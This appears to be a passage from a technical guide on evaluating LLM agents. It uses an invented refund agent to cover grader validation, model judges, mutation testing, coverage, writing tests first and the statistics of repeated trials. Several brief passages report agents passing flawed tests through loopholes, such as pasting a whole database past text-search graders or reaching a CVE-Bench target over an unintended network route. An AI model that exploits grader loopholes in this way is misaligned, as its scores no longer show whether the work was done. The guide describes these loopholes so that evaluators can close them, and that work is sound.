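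Next, the team runs the reference solution and confirms that it passes. It should repeat this regularly, because a sound test can break later. In 12 of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. Audits by cheap models often gave conflicting results about which tasks had this fault, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. At the shop, the simulated payment service might check card expiry dates against the real calendar. If the card in the kettle case expired in December 2026, every refund to it would fail from January 2027, including the one in the reference solution.

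The test's limits should also exceed what the reference solution needs. Buchanan and colleagues raised tight limits on time, memory and processors to at least 1.5 times what the solution and grader needed. Even then, more than half of the failed trials ended because time ran out. Allowing 32 times as much time closed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4, so most of that gap had reflected speed. Speed matters for a refund agent, but the shop should base its time limit on how long customers will wait.

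The third check is whether an agent that does nothing fails. Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return her kettle and says she will decide tomorrow. The correct result is no refund and no escalation, so a test that inspects only the database would pass an agent that never replied. The test must also check that the reply answers her question correctly. It is also worth trying other simple agents, such as one that pastes the whole database into its reply. That agent would pass a few more τ-bench tasks, because their graders only searched for certain text.

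Fourth, the task instructions must cover everything the grader checks. Of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks, 16 broke this rule or had graders that otherwise didn't match the instructions. One task was to speed up a database query, but its grader also checked that the database file was byte-for-byte unchanged, which wasn't in the instructions. For the refund agent, the relevant instructions are the shop's, since customers don't know the policy. The kettle case requires the reply to include the amount refunded, which is fair only if the shop has told the agent to include it.

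Finally, somebody has to read traces, including those of runs that passed. Nadgir and colleagues checked whether the agent had actually solved the task in failed runs, and whether it had followed the wrong procedure or done the wrong calculation in passed runs. In both, they checked whether the answer was already available in a file. Tasks with extreme scores are a good place to start. Anthropic says that if a strong model never passes a task in many trials, the task is usually broken. A task that agents always pass can be suspicious too. In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack because the test network let them contact the target server directly. Closing this route lowered their success rate by 10 percentage points.

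Models can do some of this reading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a system that compares the instructions, reference solution and grader in a single pass, though experts still have to confirm its findings. Buchanan and colleagues' system flagged 20 of the 28 tasks they eventually repaired, and 15 others. On 34 tasks from another collection, it flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those. The reviewers also found faults it missed, such as an incorrect reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. A model can therefore suggest which cases to examine first, but an unflagged case still needs the five checks.

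### Grading the result or the steps

The kettle case already forbids a refund before the identity check, because that order is the shop's own rule and you can't tell from the final database whether the agent followed it. The grader can enforce this one rule without restricting the agent's other steps. For each call to issue_refund, it looks for an earlier successful call to verify_identity for the same customer. The table compares this grader with two simpler ones on four runs, all of which issue the correct refund.

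| Order of calls | Final database only | Exact sequence | Database and identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify_identity, get_order, issue_refund | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| get_order, verify_identity, issue_refund | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| verify_identity, get_order twice, issue_refund | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| get_order, issue_refund, verify_identity | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Checking for the exact sequence wrongly rejects two good runs, and checking only the database accepts a bad one. Checking for a list of required calls would not be enough either. Anthropic's example of a refund test lists verify_identity and process_refund as required, but a grader that checks only that both calls occur will accept the last run in the table.

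Steps also help explain a failure. Anthropic suggests partial credit for an agent that understands the problem and verifies the customer but can't complete the refund. This helps developers see progress, but the run should still count as a failure. The team can record each check separately and count a run as successful only if it passes all of them.

### Validating a model judge

Tests need a model judge to check some conditions, such as whether a reply falsely claims that the agent has sent the money. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, used a judge that nobody had validated. The judge accepted an empty reply as correct for some tasks that had no answer.

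*AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, with 100 to 200 runs labelled by a trusted expert. Suppose the shop's head of support labels 200 runs, half of which contain a false promise. The team divides them into three sets, each with equal numbers of good and bad runs:

| Set | Runs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | Examples that can go into the judge's instructions |
| Development | 80 | Comparing verdicts with labels and revising the instructions, as often as necessary |
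| Test | 80 | One final check after the last revision |

The team needs the test set because every revision of the judge uses information from the development set. After many revisions, the judge may do well on the 80 development runs and worse on new ones, even if none of the 80 appears in its instructions. If the judge does much worse on the test set, the team has to look for the reason. If the team then revises the judge again, it needs a new test set for the final check.

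When the judge and the expert disagree, the team should first read the record of the run. The judge may not have received the payment error, or the expert may have applied the label inconsistently. Rewriting the judge's instructions wouldn't fix either problem. Extra material can also distract a judge, so this judge should receive the agent's messages and the payment results, and probably little else.

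Overall agreement with the expert is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare, because a judge that passes every run will still agree almost every time. *AI Evals* therefore tracks both the share of good runs that the judge passes and the share of bad runs that it catches.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

These two rates also allow the team to correct the judge's results. Suppose that on the test set, the judge passes 38 of the 40 good runs (95%) and catches 36 of the 40 bad ones (90%). It then grades 1,000 new runs and passes 85% of them. Let $s$ be the share of good runs that it passes, $c$ the share of bad runs that it catches, and $p$ the true share of good runs. The judge passes good runs at rate $s$ and bad runs at rate $1-c$, so its reported pass rate is

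$$o = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{o+c-1}{s+c-1} = \frac{0.85+0.90-1}{0.95+0.90-1} = \frac{0.75}{0.85} \approx 0.88.$$

About 882 of the 1,000 runs were therefore good, and the judge passed 838 of them. It also passed 12 of the 118 bad runs, for a total of 850. The reported rate was too low because the judge rejected more good runs (44) than it passed bad ones (12). If a worse agent produced good runs only half the time, the same judge would give a pass rate of 52.5%, which is too high.

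The estimate of 88% is uncertain. The judge passed 38 of 40 good runs, which is consistent with a true $s$ anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Putting those values into the formula gives results from 85% to over 100%, though a result above 100% is impossible. The uncertainty about $c$ only moves the result between 86% and 89%, because few of the new runs are bad. The shop would therefore gain most from labelling more good runs. If the judge passed 380 of 400, the range due to $s$ would narrow to between 86% and 91%.

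The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones. This may stop being true if a new version of the agent words its promises differently. Arize recommends revalidating the judge whenever its model or the mix of tasks changes. Even a correct estimate of the overall rate doesn't identify which of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong.

### Breaking the agent on purpose

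A suite of fair cases with accurate graders can still have gaps. Mutation testing, another method from ordinary software testing, looks for them by planting faults. The team makes a broken copy of the agent, called a mutant, runs the suite on it and sees which tests now fail. Bhardwaj describes mutants for agents in *AgentAssay*. A program can delete or reorder instructions, remove a tool or give it a misleading description, swap the model, or cut short the material that the agent reads. The mutation score is

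$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that the suite detects}}{\text{mutants that behave differently from the original}}.$$

The shop wrote the nine earlier cases to cover every pair of customer and order details. Suppose these tests check only the final database, and each mutant follows all its remaining instructions perfectly.

| Deleted instruction | Cases that now fail |
|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity | The 2 in which a wrong postcode is the only reason to escalate |
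| Refund only within 30 days | The 2 in which the order's age is the only reason |
| Refund at most 100 dollars | The 1 in which the price is the only reason |

The suite detects all three mutants, but only one case tests the 100-dollar limit. If somebody removed that case to save money, the agent could stop enforcing the limit and still pass every test. With an added check on the order of calls, the two cases in which a refund is due would also fail if the first mutant skips the identity check altogether.

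The shop's issue_refund tool now won't run until verify_identity has succeeded, so deleting the instruction to verify customers might change nothing in the database. To try this first mutant, the shop has to disable that safeguard in its test environment. Some models may also verify customers without the instruction. Bhardwaj excludes mutants that behave like the original from the score, and presumes that a mutant is one of these if enough trials show no difference. If those trials use only the suite's own cases, this rule can exclude mutants that the suite was too weak to detect. Someone should read a few of an undetected mutant's traces before excluding it.

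Random variation makes mutants harder to detect in agents than in ordinary software. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as detected if a test's overall verdict changes, if the pass rate changes by a meaningful and statistically significant amount, or if other features of the runs, such as the tools used, clearly change. If the original agent passes a case in all eight trials, the mutant must fail at least five of eight for the difference in pass rates to be significant at the usual 5% level. As with Yadav's planted defects, the team should compare results case by case rather than rely on the suite's average.

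Running ten mutants on 20 cases, with eight trials of each combination, takes 1,600 conversations. To reduce this number, Bhardwaj suggests using only the most informative kinds of mutant and stopping the trials once the result is clear. The shop could start by deleting each rule whose loss would cost it money.

A high mutation score is reassuring only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Bhardwaj proves that a suite with a given score has at least a certain chance of detecting a real fault, but the proof assumes that complicated faults contain simple ones like those planted. A real model update may alter many behaviours slightly, and deleting one sentence does not imitate that well.

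### What coverage leaves out

Coverage measures how much of the agent the tests exercise. Tool coverage is the share of the available tools that the agent calls at least once during the tests. The kettle case uses three of the refund agent's four tools, for 75%, and the version dated 20 April adds escalate, for 100%. But the kettle costs 64 dollars in both cases, so if somebody deleted the 100-dollar limit, both tests would still pass, with full tool coverage.

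Path coverage counts different sequences of actions and tool calls. Nobody knows how many sequences are possible, so Bhardwaj borrows an estimate that ecologists use for the number of species in an area:

$$\text{estimated paths} = d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $d$ is the number of different paths observed, $f_1$ the number seen exactly once, and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. If the shop's tests produce 12 paths, 6 of them seen once and 3 seen twice, the estimate is 18 and the coverage is 67%. This measure ignores what the agent passes to each tool. Refunding the right toaster and refunding the wrong one follow the same path.

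Both measures record what happened during the tests, whether or not a grader would have caught a mistake. They are still worth calculating because they require only the traces the team already has. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test leads the agent to call the escalate tool, the suite can't reveal whether the tool sends customers to the wrong department.

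## Choosing when to write the tests

The shop wrote most of its tests after seeing how the refund agent failed. It could instead have written them from the refund policy before anyone built the agent. Programmers call writing tests first test-driven development. A programmer writes a small test that fails, writes enough code to make it pass, then tidies the code, rerunning the test to catch mistakes. Behaviour-driven development applies the same idea to scenarios that customers or managers can read, often in the form "given, when, then". For example, given a kettle delivered 12 days ago, when a verified customer asks for her money back, then the agent refunds 64 dollars.

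In ordinary software, the order of writing code and tests seems to matter little. Across 12 experiments with 411 participants, *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) found no significant difference in code quality between newcomers who wrote tests just before the code and those who wrote them just after.

### What does not carry over to agents

A test of ordinary code can check for an exact result. A function that calculates the refund for the kettle must return 64, but an agent can tell the customer about the refund in many ways.

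Ordinary code also gives the same result each time, so a test that starts passing shows that the change worked. An agent's results vary between trials, so a team has to compare success rates instead.

Finally, a programmer can list the inputs that matter to a small function, such as 30 and 31 days since delivery, but not everything customers might write to an agent.

A pass or fail verdict can be clear even when several responses are acceptable. In the kettle case, any conversation that leads to the right refund passes. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore go too far when they add, in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, that such verdicts suit agents poorly because more than one response may be acceptable.

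### A process that continues after release

Xia and colleagues published their own process in November 2024 and have since revised it. It has four steps:

1. Plan. The team turns users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's initial design into a list of things to evaluate. It ranks them by how much harm a failure would do, how sensitive the field is, and how much risk the people affected will accept.
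2. Write test cases. These come from existing benchmarks, documents about the field, experts and, where real data is scarce, a language model.
3. Evaluate. The team tests the agent before release and monitors it afterwards. It examines final results and steps along the way, such as retrieved documents. People review the uncertain or high-risk cases.
4. Analyse and improve. The agent can make some adjustments while running, such as trying another tool when one keeps failing. Developers handle larger changes, such as a new design or a different model.

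The team then repeats the process, using what happened in live use to revise the design, the test cases and the plan. If several of the shop's customers had closed cards, the team might add a test, change issue_refund, and give failed payments a higher priority.

Xia and colleagues based the process on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 from industry. In 93% of the academic sources, evaluation took place only before release, compared with 44% of the industry sources. The results were used to improve the agent in 29% of the academic sources, compared with 81% of those from industry.

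The evidence for the process is thin. The researchers applied it to an assistant for Australian tax professionals, where it led them to fix redundant searches and irrelevant citations. But they worked on the project mainly before release, so they did not try returning from live use to design, the step that most distinguishes their process from test-driven development. They do not report scores from before and after the changes or compare the process with another way of working. They also found similar steps in three practitioners' posts, which suggests that the process is realistic but not that it produces better agents.

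### The dispute over writing tests first

Xia and colleagues' version of evaluation-driven development doesn't require tests to come first. Other people use the term more strictly, to mean that tests must come first, and disagree about whether that is a good idea.

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the agent has them, then working on the agent until it does well on those tests. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and writing a test forces them to agree on what the agent should do. A team that waits may have to work out what counts as success from a system already in use. Anthropic also builds features in the hope that models will soon be good enough for them. If the tests already exist, the company can run them on each new model to see which features now work.

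In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no". Language models can fail in too many ways to predict which will occur, so a team that starts with tests may get stuck deciding what to measure, or measure things that don't affect users. Husain and Shankar recommend starting with error analysis and writing tests for the failures found. They make an exception for specific constraints where success is clear in advance, such as never mentioning competitors.

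The refund agent's known rules fall under that exception. Anyone with the policy could have written tests for the 30-day limit, the 100-dollar limit and the identity check before the agent existed. But the team learned only from traces that the agent often left out when the money would arrive.

Sometimes a team knows the rule an agent must follow but can't foresee what will cause the agent to break it. Everyone at the shop knew that the agent must refund the right order, but they learned only from traces that customers with several orders caused trouble. In such cases, the team can take the conditions for passing from the policy but has to observe the agent to find the situation to test.

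The two sides differ less in practice than their advice suggests. Anthropic also recommends drawing the first tasks from real failures. The team behind its coding agent, Claude Code, began by making rapid changes based on feedback from employees and other users, and added tests later. LangChain decides which behaviours it wants and writes tests for them, but also treats every error its developers encounter as a possible test.

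Disagreement remains over qualities that people recognise only when they see them, such as whether an explanation is clear. Husain and Shankar have the better argument here, because reviewers' criteria change as they read, and a model judge needs a hundred or more labelled runs, which a team can't collect before some version of the agent exists. Anthropic has the better argument about abilities that no current model has, because there are no useful traces to read yet. For a new feature with clear rules, such as a refund of part of an order, checks in code take little enough work to write first.

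### Whether tests-first produces better agents

No controlled study in this literature compares agents whose tests were written first with agents whose tests were written later. The closest work is *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026), which automates the tests-first approach. A person writes a detailed specification of the agent's tools, rules and decisions. One coding agent turns the specification into tests, each of which must follow from a particular clause. A second coding agent edits the new agent's prompt and tool descriptions until it passes the visible tests. The system holds back 30% to 60% of the tests to check whether the new agent has learned the rules or only the visible examples.

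Rehan tried this with four agents, for customer support, data analysis, incident response and expense approval. Each had an original specification and an extended one with new rules or tools. The system attempted each version three times, always with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Original specification | Extended specification |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed every visible test | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
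| Hidden tests passed | 97% | 78% |
| Tests of original behaviour still passed | | 97% |

The last two rows cover only the successful attempts, so they probably make the method look better than it is. Adding to an existing agent was harder than building it, although the additions rarely broke what already worked. The extended version of the support agent averaged only 63% on its hidden tests.

Two of the five failures with extended specifications came from tests that contradicted each other, which can happen when a specification is vague. If it doesn't define an "ambiguous" request, for example, one test may require the agent to ask what "top customers" means while another requires it to answer immediately. Rehan therefore allows specifications to include examples of such terms. These failures support Anthropic's point that tests expose unclear requirements, but they also show that a model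 can turn an unclear requirement into tests that no agent can pass together.

The experiment shows that a coding agent can use tests to make another agent follow a written specification. Rehan had no comparison group whose tests were written later, so the experiment can't establish whether writing them first helped. The hidden tests came from the same specification as the visible ones, so they don't measure how the agent would handle problems the specification's author had not foreseen.

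A separate project with the same abbreviation, *TDAD* (2026), studied coding agents that repair ordinary software. Telling smaller models to follow test-driven development made them break more existing features, whereas telling them which tests a change could affect reduced such breakage. These results are about how agents write code, so they only hint at how people should build agents. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) studied human programmers and linked better results to working in small, even steps. It found that whether they wrote tests before or after the code had no important influence. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same is true when people develop agents.

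### One full cycle: adding partial refunds

Suppose the shop wants its agent to refund individual items in an order. The issue_refund tool can now refund only whole orders, and the agent escalates anything else. The team writes 12 test cases before changing anything. The agent must pay in eight of them and must refuse and escalate in the other four.

To write the cases, the shop has to decide how its 100-dollar limit applies to the two 60-dollar lamps in the earlier example. It decides that the limit covers all refunds on one order, including any already made.

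The table shows how many of eight trials pass for the old agent and two new versions. The numbers are invented.

| Case | The customer wants money back for | Correct result | Old agent | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of two items, 40 dollars | Refund 40 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Two of three items, 35 dollars together | Refund 35 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | One of two identical 12-dollar mugs | Refund 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
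| 4 | A 90-dollar item from a 150-dollar order | Refund 90 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | Two 50-dollar items from a 130-dollar order | Refund 100 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | A 30-dollar item, after an earlier refund of 70 | Refund 30 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | A 60-dollar item from a 100-dollar order, bought with a 10-dollar voucher | Refund 60, later corrected to 54 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | An 80-dollar order, but then decides to keep a 25-dollar item | Refund 55 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
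| 9 | Two 60-dollar lamps | Escalate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | An item that the shop has already refunded | Escalate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | A 20-dollar item delivered 31 days ago | Escalate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | A 45-dollar item, after an earlier refund of 70 | Escalate | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The old agent's 33% score comes entirely from the four cases that call for a refusal. It can't make partial refunds, so it was almost certain to pass them. In test-driven development, a new test should fail at first, since one that already passes may not be checking anything. Because these four already pass, the team can instead run them on a deliberately broken agent that pays every partial refund. They should fail there.

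The team then changes issue_refund so that it accepts a list of items and works out the amount, and adds instructions on when to use this. Version 1 passes 71 of the 96 trials, or 74%. The traces reveal a different reason for the failures in each of four cases:

- In case 4, the agent sometimes escalates because the whole order cost more than 100 dollars. The team adds a sentence explaining that the limit applies to the money refunded.
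- In case 7, the agent is right and the test is wrong. The person who wrote the case forgot the voucher, while the programmer who changed the tool spread the discount over the whole order. The shop confirms that 54 dollars is correct, so the team corrects the case. It would have noticed the conflict sooner if it had run the reference solution as soon as the new tool was ready.
- In case 8, the agent often refunds the whole order after the customer has changed her mind. The team tells it to confirm the list of items before paying.
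- In case 12, the agent pays too much because get_order doesn't show earlier refunds. Better instructions wouldn't help, so the team adds those refunds to the tool's results. The old agent passed this case every time, but the new ability created a new way to overpay.

Version 2 passes 93 trials, or 97%. The gain is smaller than it looks, because version 1 would have scored 82% with case 7 corrected. The team should regrade the old traces before comparing the two versions.

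Next, the team runs its 20 existing cases. One of them, in which a payment fails because the card is closed, drops from eight passes to two. The new list of earlier refunds includes failed attempts, so when the agent looks at the order again after the payment error, it finds a refund and tells the customer her money is on its way. The team limits the list to completed refunds and runs both sets of cases again.

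If the results hold, 11 of the new cases can move to the regression suite, which Anthropic calls graduation, and case 8 stays among the capability tests. The team should run more trials first, because eight passes in eight trials are not quite enough to show that the agent passes a case reliably. An agent with a 70% success rate on a case has a 6% chance of passing all eight trials, and an unreliable case would cause false alarms in the regression suite.

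In *AI Evals*, a test that always passes is a candidate to be run less often or retired, especially if it needs a model judge. This fits poorly with graduation, but the difference is mostly about cost. The shop can keep the refund cases that code can grade and run the ones that need an expensive model judge less often.

The capability suite needs new, harder cases once most of the old ones have moved out of it. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests were one-attempt coding tasks, so they didn't measure the model's progress on longer work.

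### Faster tests before slower ones

Running all 32 cases eight times takes 256 conversations, too many to repeat after every small edit. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe how BMW and Amazon Web Services arrange tests in layers. A change has to pass the fast tests before it reaches the slow ones. The shop could use these three layers:

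| Layer | Role of the model | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | None, or replies written in advance | issue_refund pays 54 dollars for the item bought with a voucher | Whether the model uses the tool correctly |
| Single decisions | Replies written in advance, then the real model | After seeing an earlier refund of 70 dollars, the model escalates a request for 45 | Mistakes before or after that decision |
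| Whole tasks | The real model throughout | The 12 new cases and the 20 old ones | Situations that no case covers |

Component tests are ordinary software tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing each tool separately in normal use, unusual cases and failures. In its search tool example, an empty query must produce an error, and a failed connection must produce a message explaining the problem.

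For the layers above, Kohl and colleagues use mocks, which are stand-ins with the same interface as the parts they replace. A mocked model instantly returns replies that the tester has written, at no charge, so the tester can easily create situations that the real model rarely produces. The shop could script a call to issue_refund before verify_identity and check that the tool rejects the call. But scripting the calls in the correct order doesn't test whether the real model would make them in that order.

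Kohl and colleagues script the conversation up to the point they want to test, then switch to the real model. In one test of BMW's driver assistant, the script covers the greeting and a check of the vehicle. The customer then asks for winter tyres, and the real model has to look up free appointments and book one. The test checks the tool calls in the trace, not the wording of the reply, so testers can translate the customer's message and reuse the check in another language.

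This resembles a decision-point continuation, except that the tester invents the earlier turns instead of taking them from a recording. The shop can therefore test a decision about partial refunds before any customer has asked for one.

The rule that every test in a layer must pass works well for components, which behave the same way each time, but it is too strict for the real model. If an agent makes each of 20 decisions correctly 98% of the time, it will get all 20 right in only 67% of runs, so the rule would block a third of harmless changes. The layer that tests the real model needs repeated trials and a pass threshold, which the next section discusses.

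Kohl and colleagues report that the layers made failures easier to trace and tests cheaper to run, but they give no measurements and say a large comparative study is still needed. The evidence that many projects neglect the lower layers is stronger. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the harness code that handles a model's output in ten popular open-source agents. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in that code and detected 34% of planted faults. The detection rate ranged from 4% in one project to 71% in another. The researchers' own test generator then found 122 bugs in these agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

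For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source projects and found that tests rarely covered limits, hostile inputs or failures that develop over several tool calls. The partial refund that takes an order's refund total from 70 dollars to 115 involves both a limit and a sequence of calls. Each tool would do what its programmer intended, so the component tests could all pass while the agent overpaid.

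The shop should also report each layer separately. LangChain leaves component tests out of its model scores because any model passes them. If the shop added 100 passing component tests to its 12 new cases, the old agent's score would rise from 33% to 93%, although it still couldn't make partial refunds.

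## Deciding whether a change helped

Suppose the refund agent passes 40 of 50 test cases, with one trial of each. Its score is 80%, and the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the next version scores 84%, the team has learned almost nothing about which version is better.

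A single run of an agent is only "one draw", as Jarmak puts it in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran 12 setups of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and setting the temperature to zero didn't help. On one task, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

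### When to add tasks and when to add trials

A score can vary because a different set of tasks would have been easier or harder, and because the agent does better or worse on the same tasks from one trial to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. If a suite has $N$ tasks with $K$ trials each, and the agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the standard error is

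$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)}.$$

Suppose the agent always passes 30 of its 50 tasks and passes the other 20 half the time. Its average is 80%, the variance between tasks is 0.06, and the mean variance between trials is 0.10.

| Design | Conversations | Standard error for these exact tasks | Standard error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|
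| 50 tasks, 1 trial each | 50 | 4.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 50 tasks, 8 trials each | 400 | 1.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 trial each | 400 | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |

If the team wants to know how the agent handles similar requests, it should add tasks, because even unlimited trials of the same 50 tasks would leave a standard error of 3.5 points. If the team wants to know whether the agent still passes a fixed regression suite, running more trials is enough and takes less work, since every new task needs records, a checker and a review.

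More trials also help in comparing two versions, because both face the same tasks and differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many trials as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

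### Comparing two versions task by task

Suppose the old version passes 35 of 50 tasks and the new one passes 40, again with one trial each.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 32 | 3 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 7 |

Only the 11 tasks with different results matter for the comparison. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, is

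$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{0}+\binom{11}{1}+\binom{11}{2}+\binom{11}{3}}{2^{11}} = \frac{464}{2048} \approx 0.23.$$

Chance alone would produce such a result 23% of the time, so the team can't conclude that the new version is better. It can't conclude that the versions are equal either, because the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −3 to +23 points.

The number of losses matters as well as the net gain. A net gain of five tasks would give $p = 0.06$ if no tasks were lost, but $p = 0.42$ if 15 were gained and 10 lost. Even an unchanged agent gains and loses tasks between runs. If it passes each of 20 tasks half the time, two runs would disagree on ten of them on average.

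*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) used the same exact test to compare coding agents that had attempted each task once. When an unchanged agent attempted the same 128 tasks again, its score moved by 1.17 points. Over eight runs, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35. Extra trials are most useful on tasks that an agent solves only some of the time.

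If each task has several trials, the team can calculate the difference in success rates for each task and then take the average. In the earlier partial-refund example, version 1 passed 82% of its trials after the correction to case 7, and version 2 passed 97%. The gain of 14.6 points has a standard error of about 2.5 points for those 12 cases, so version 2 is clearly better on them. The gain is less certain for other partial refunds, where the standard error is 8.8 points, because the whole gain comes from three cases. Treating the 96 trials as 96 separate tasks would give a standard error of 4.3 points, which is too high for the 12 cases and too low for other partial refunds.

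Related tasks can mislead in the same way. Nguyen groups tasks from the same software project because they tend to succeed and fail together. Each of the shop's pairs of cases, such as the kettles delivered 30 and 31 days ago, also belongs in one group.

### Noise from the test setup

An agent's score can change because of the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power. With no limits, the score was six points higher than with strict ones, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors was 0.5% instead of 5.8%.

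Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended level removed most of the errors without clearly changing the score. Raising them further made the tasks easier, for example by giving the agent enough memory to install large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends doubting differences of less than three points between published scores unless the setups match. Its staff have also seen pass rates change with the time of day, but they haven't measured this properly.

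Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are counted. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The shop should compare two versions only on cases that both could attempt, and decide beforehand which errors justify repeating a trial. It is fair to repeat a trial because the payment simulator was offline, but repeating one because the agent flooded the simulator with requests would hide a real fault.

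A team can measure how large such effects are by running the same version several times and comparing the scores. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unchanged baseline three times before judging its modifications, most of which it ran only once. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applied the idea to automated agent development and tested every finished agent several times. In 9 of 117 configurations, repeated development runs produced agents whose scores differed no more than noise alone would explain.

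The shop should also run both versions during the same hours, alternating between them. If it tests the old version on Monday and the new one on Friday, a slower model service on Friday could look like a fault in the new version.

### How many trials it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the agent used to pass a case 90% of the time, and the team wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real fall. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 1.282. If the 90% is a fixed target, the number of trials is

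$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 1.282\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 100.$$

If the team has to measure both versions, the uncertainty in the old version's rate counts too, and each version needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{0.1^2} \approx 214.$$

That is 428 trials in total instead of 100. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 745 trials of each version. Saved results can serve as the fixed target only if they come from many more than eight trials and nothing else has changed since.

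These numbers apply to repeated trials of one case or to randomly chosen requests. A fixed suite can need fewer trials in total if the team spreads them evenly across its cases, because cases that always pass or always fail add no variation.

Measurements of coding agents lead to similar numbers. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical run-to-run variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent over the 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. The calculation accounts only for variation between runs, so it applies to those 500 tasks and not to software repairs in general. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that about 21 runs of each agent were enough to detect one model upgrade, but that telling apart different agents on the same model would take 39 to 113.

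### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A team can often save trials by checking the results as they come in. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score of whether the results fit a success rate of 80% better than one of 90%. With the same error rates as before:

- A pass adds $\ln(0.8/0.9) = -0.118$.
- A failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693$.
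- At $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$ or below, the team stops and concludes that the rate has not fallen.
- At $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$ or above, it stops and concludes that the rate has fallen.

Twenty straight passes give −2.36 and five straight failures give 3.47, and either result is enough to decide. Each failure cancels about six passes, so an agent that fails only once, early on, needs 26 trials in total to reach the lower limit.

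The test takes about 54 trials on average, roughly half the fixed number, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 and 34, but his formula gives about 54 for both. If the true rate is 85%, the average is nearly 80 trials, and some tests run much longer.

The team therefore needs a maximum number of trials. Bhardwaj suggests 30 for routine testing, which he considers adequate for falls of at least 15 points. That would be too few for the ten-point fall here. A test of an agent that still succeeds 90% of the time would reach the lower limit within 30 trials only 27% of the time, and most of the other tests would be inconclusive.

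The team has to set the limits before the first trial. If it instead calculates an ordinary p-value after every trial and stops as soon as one falls below 0.05, its false alarm rate will be far above the intended 5%.

### What AgentAssay adds

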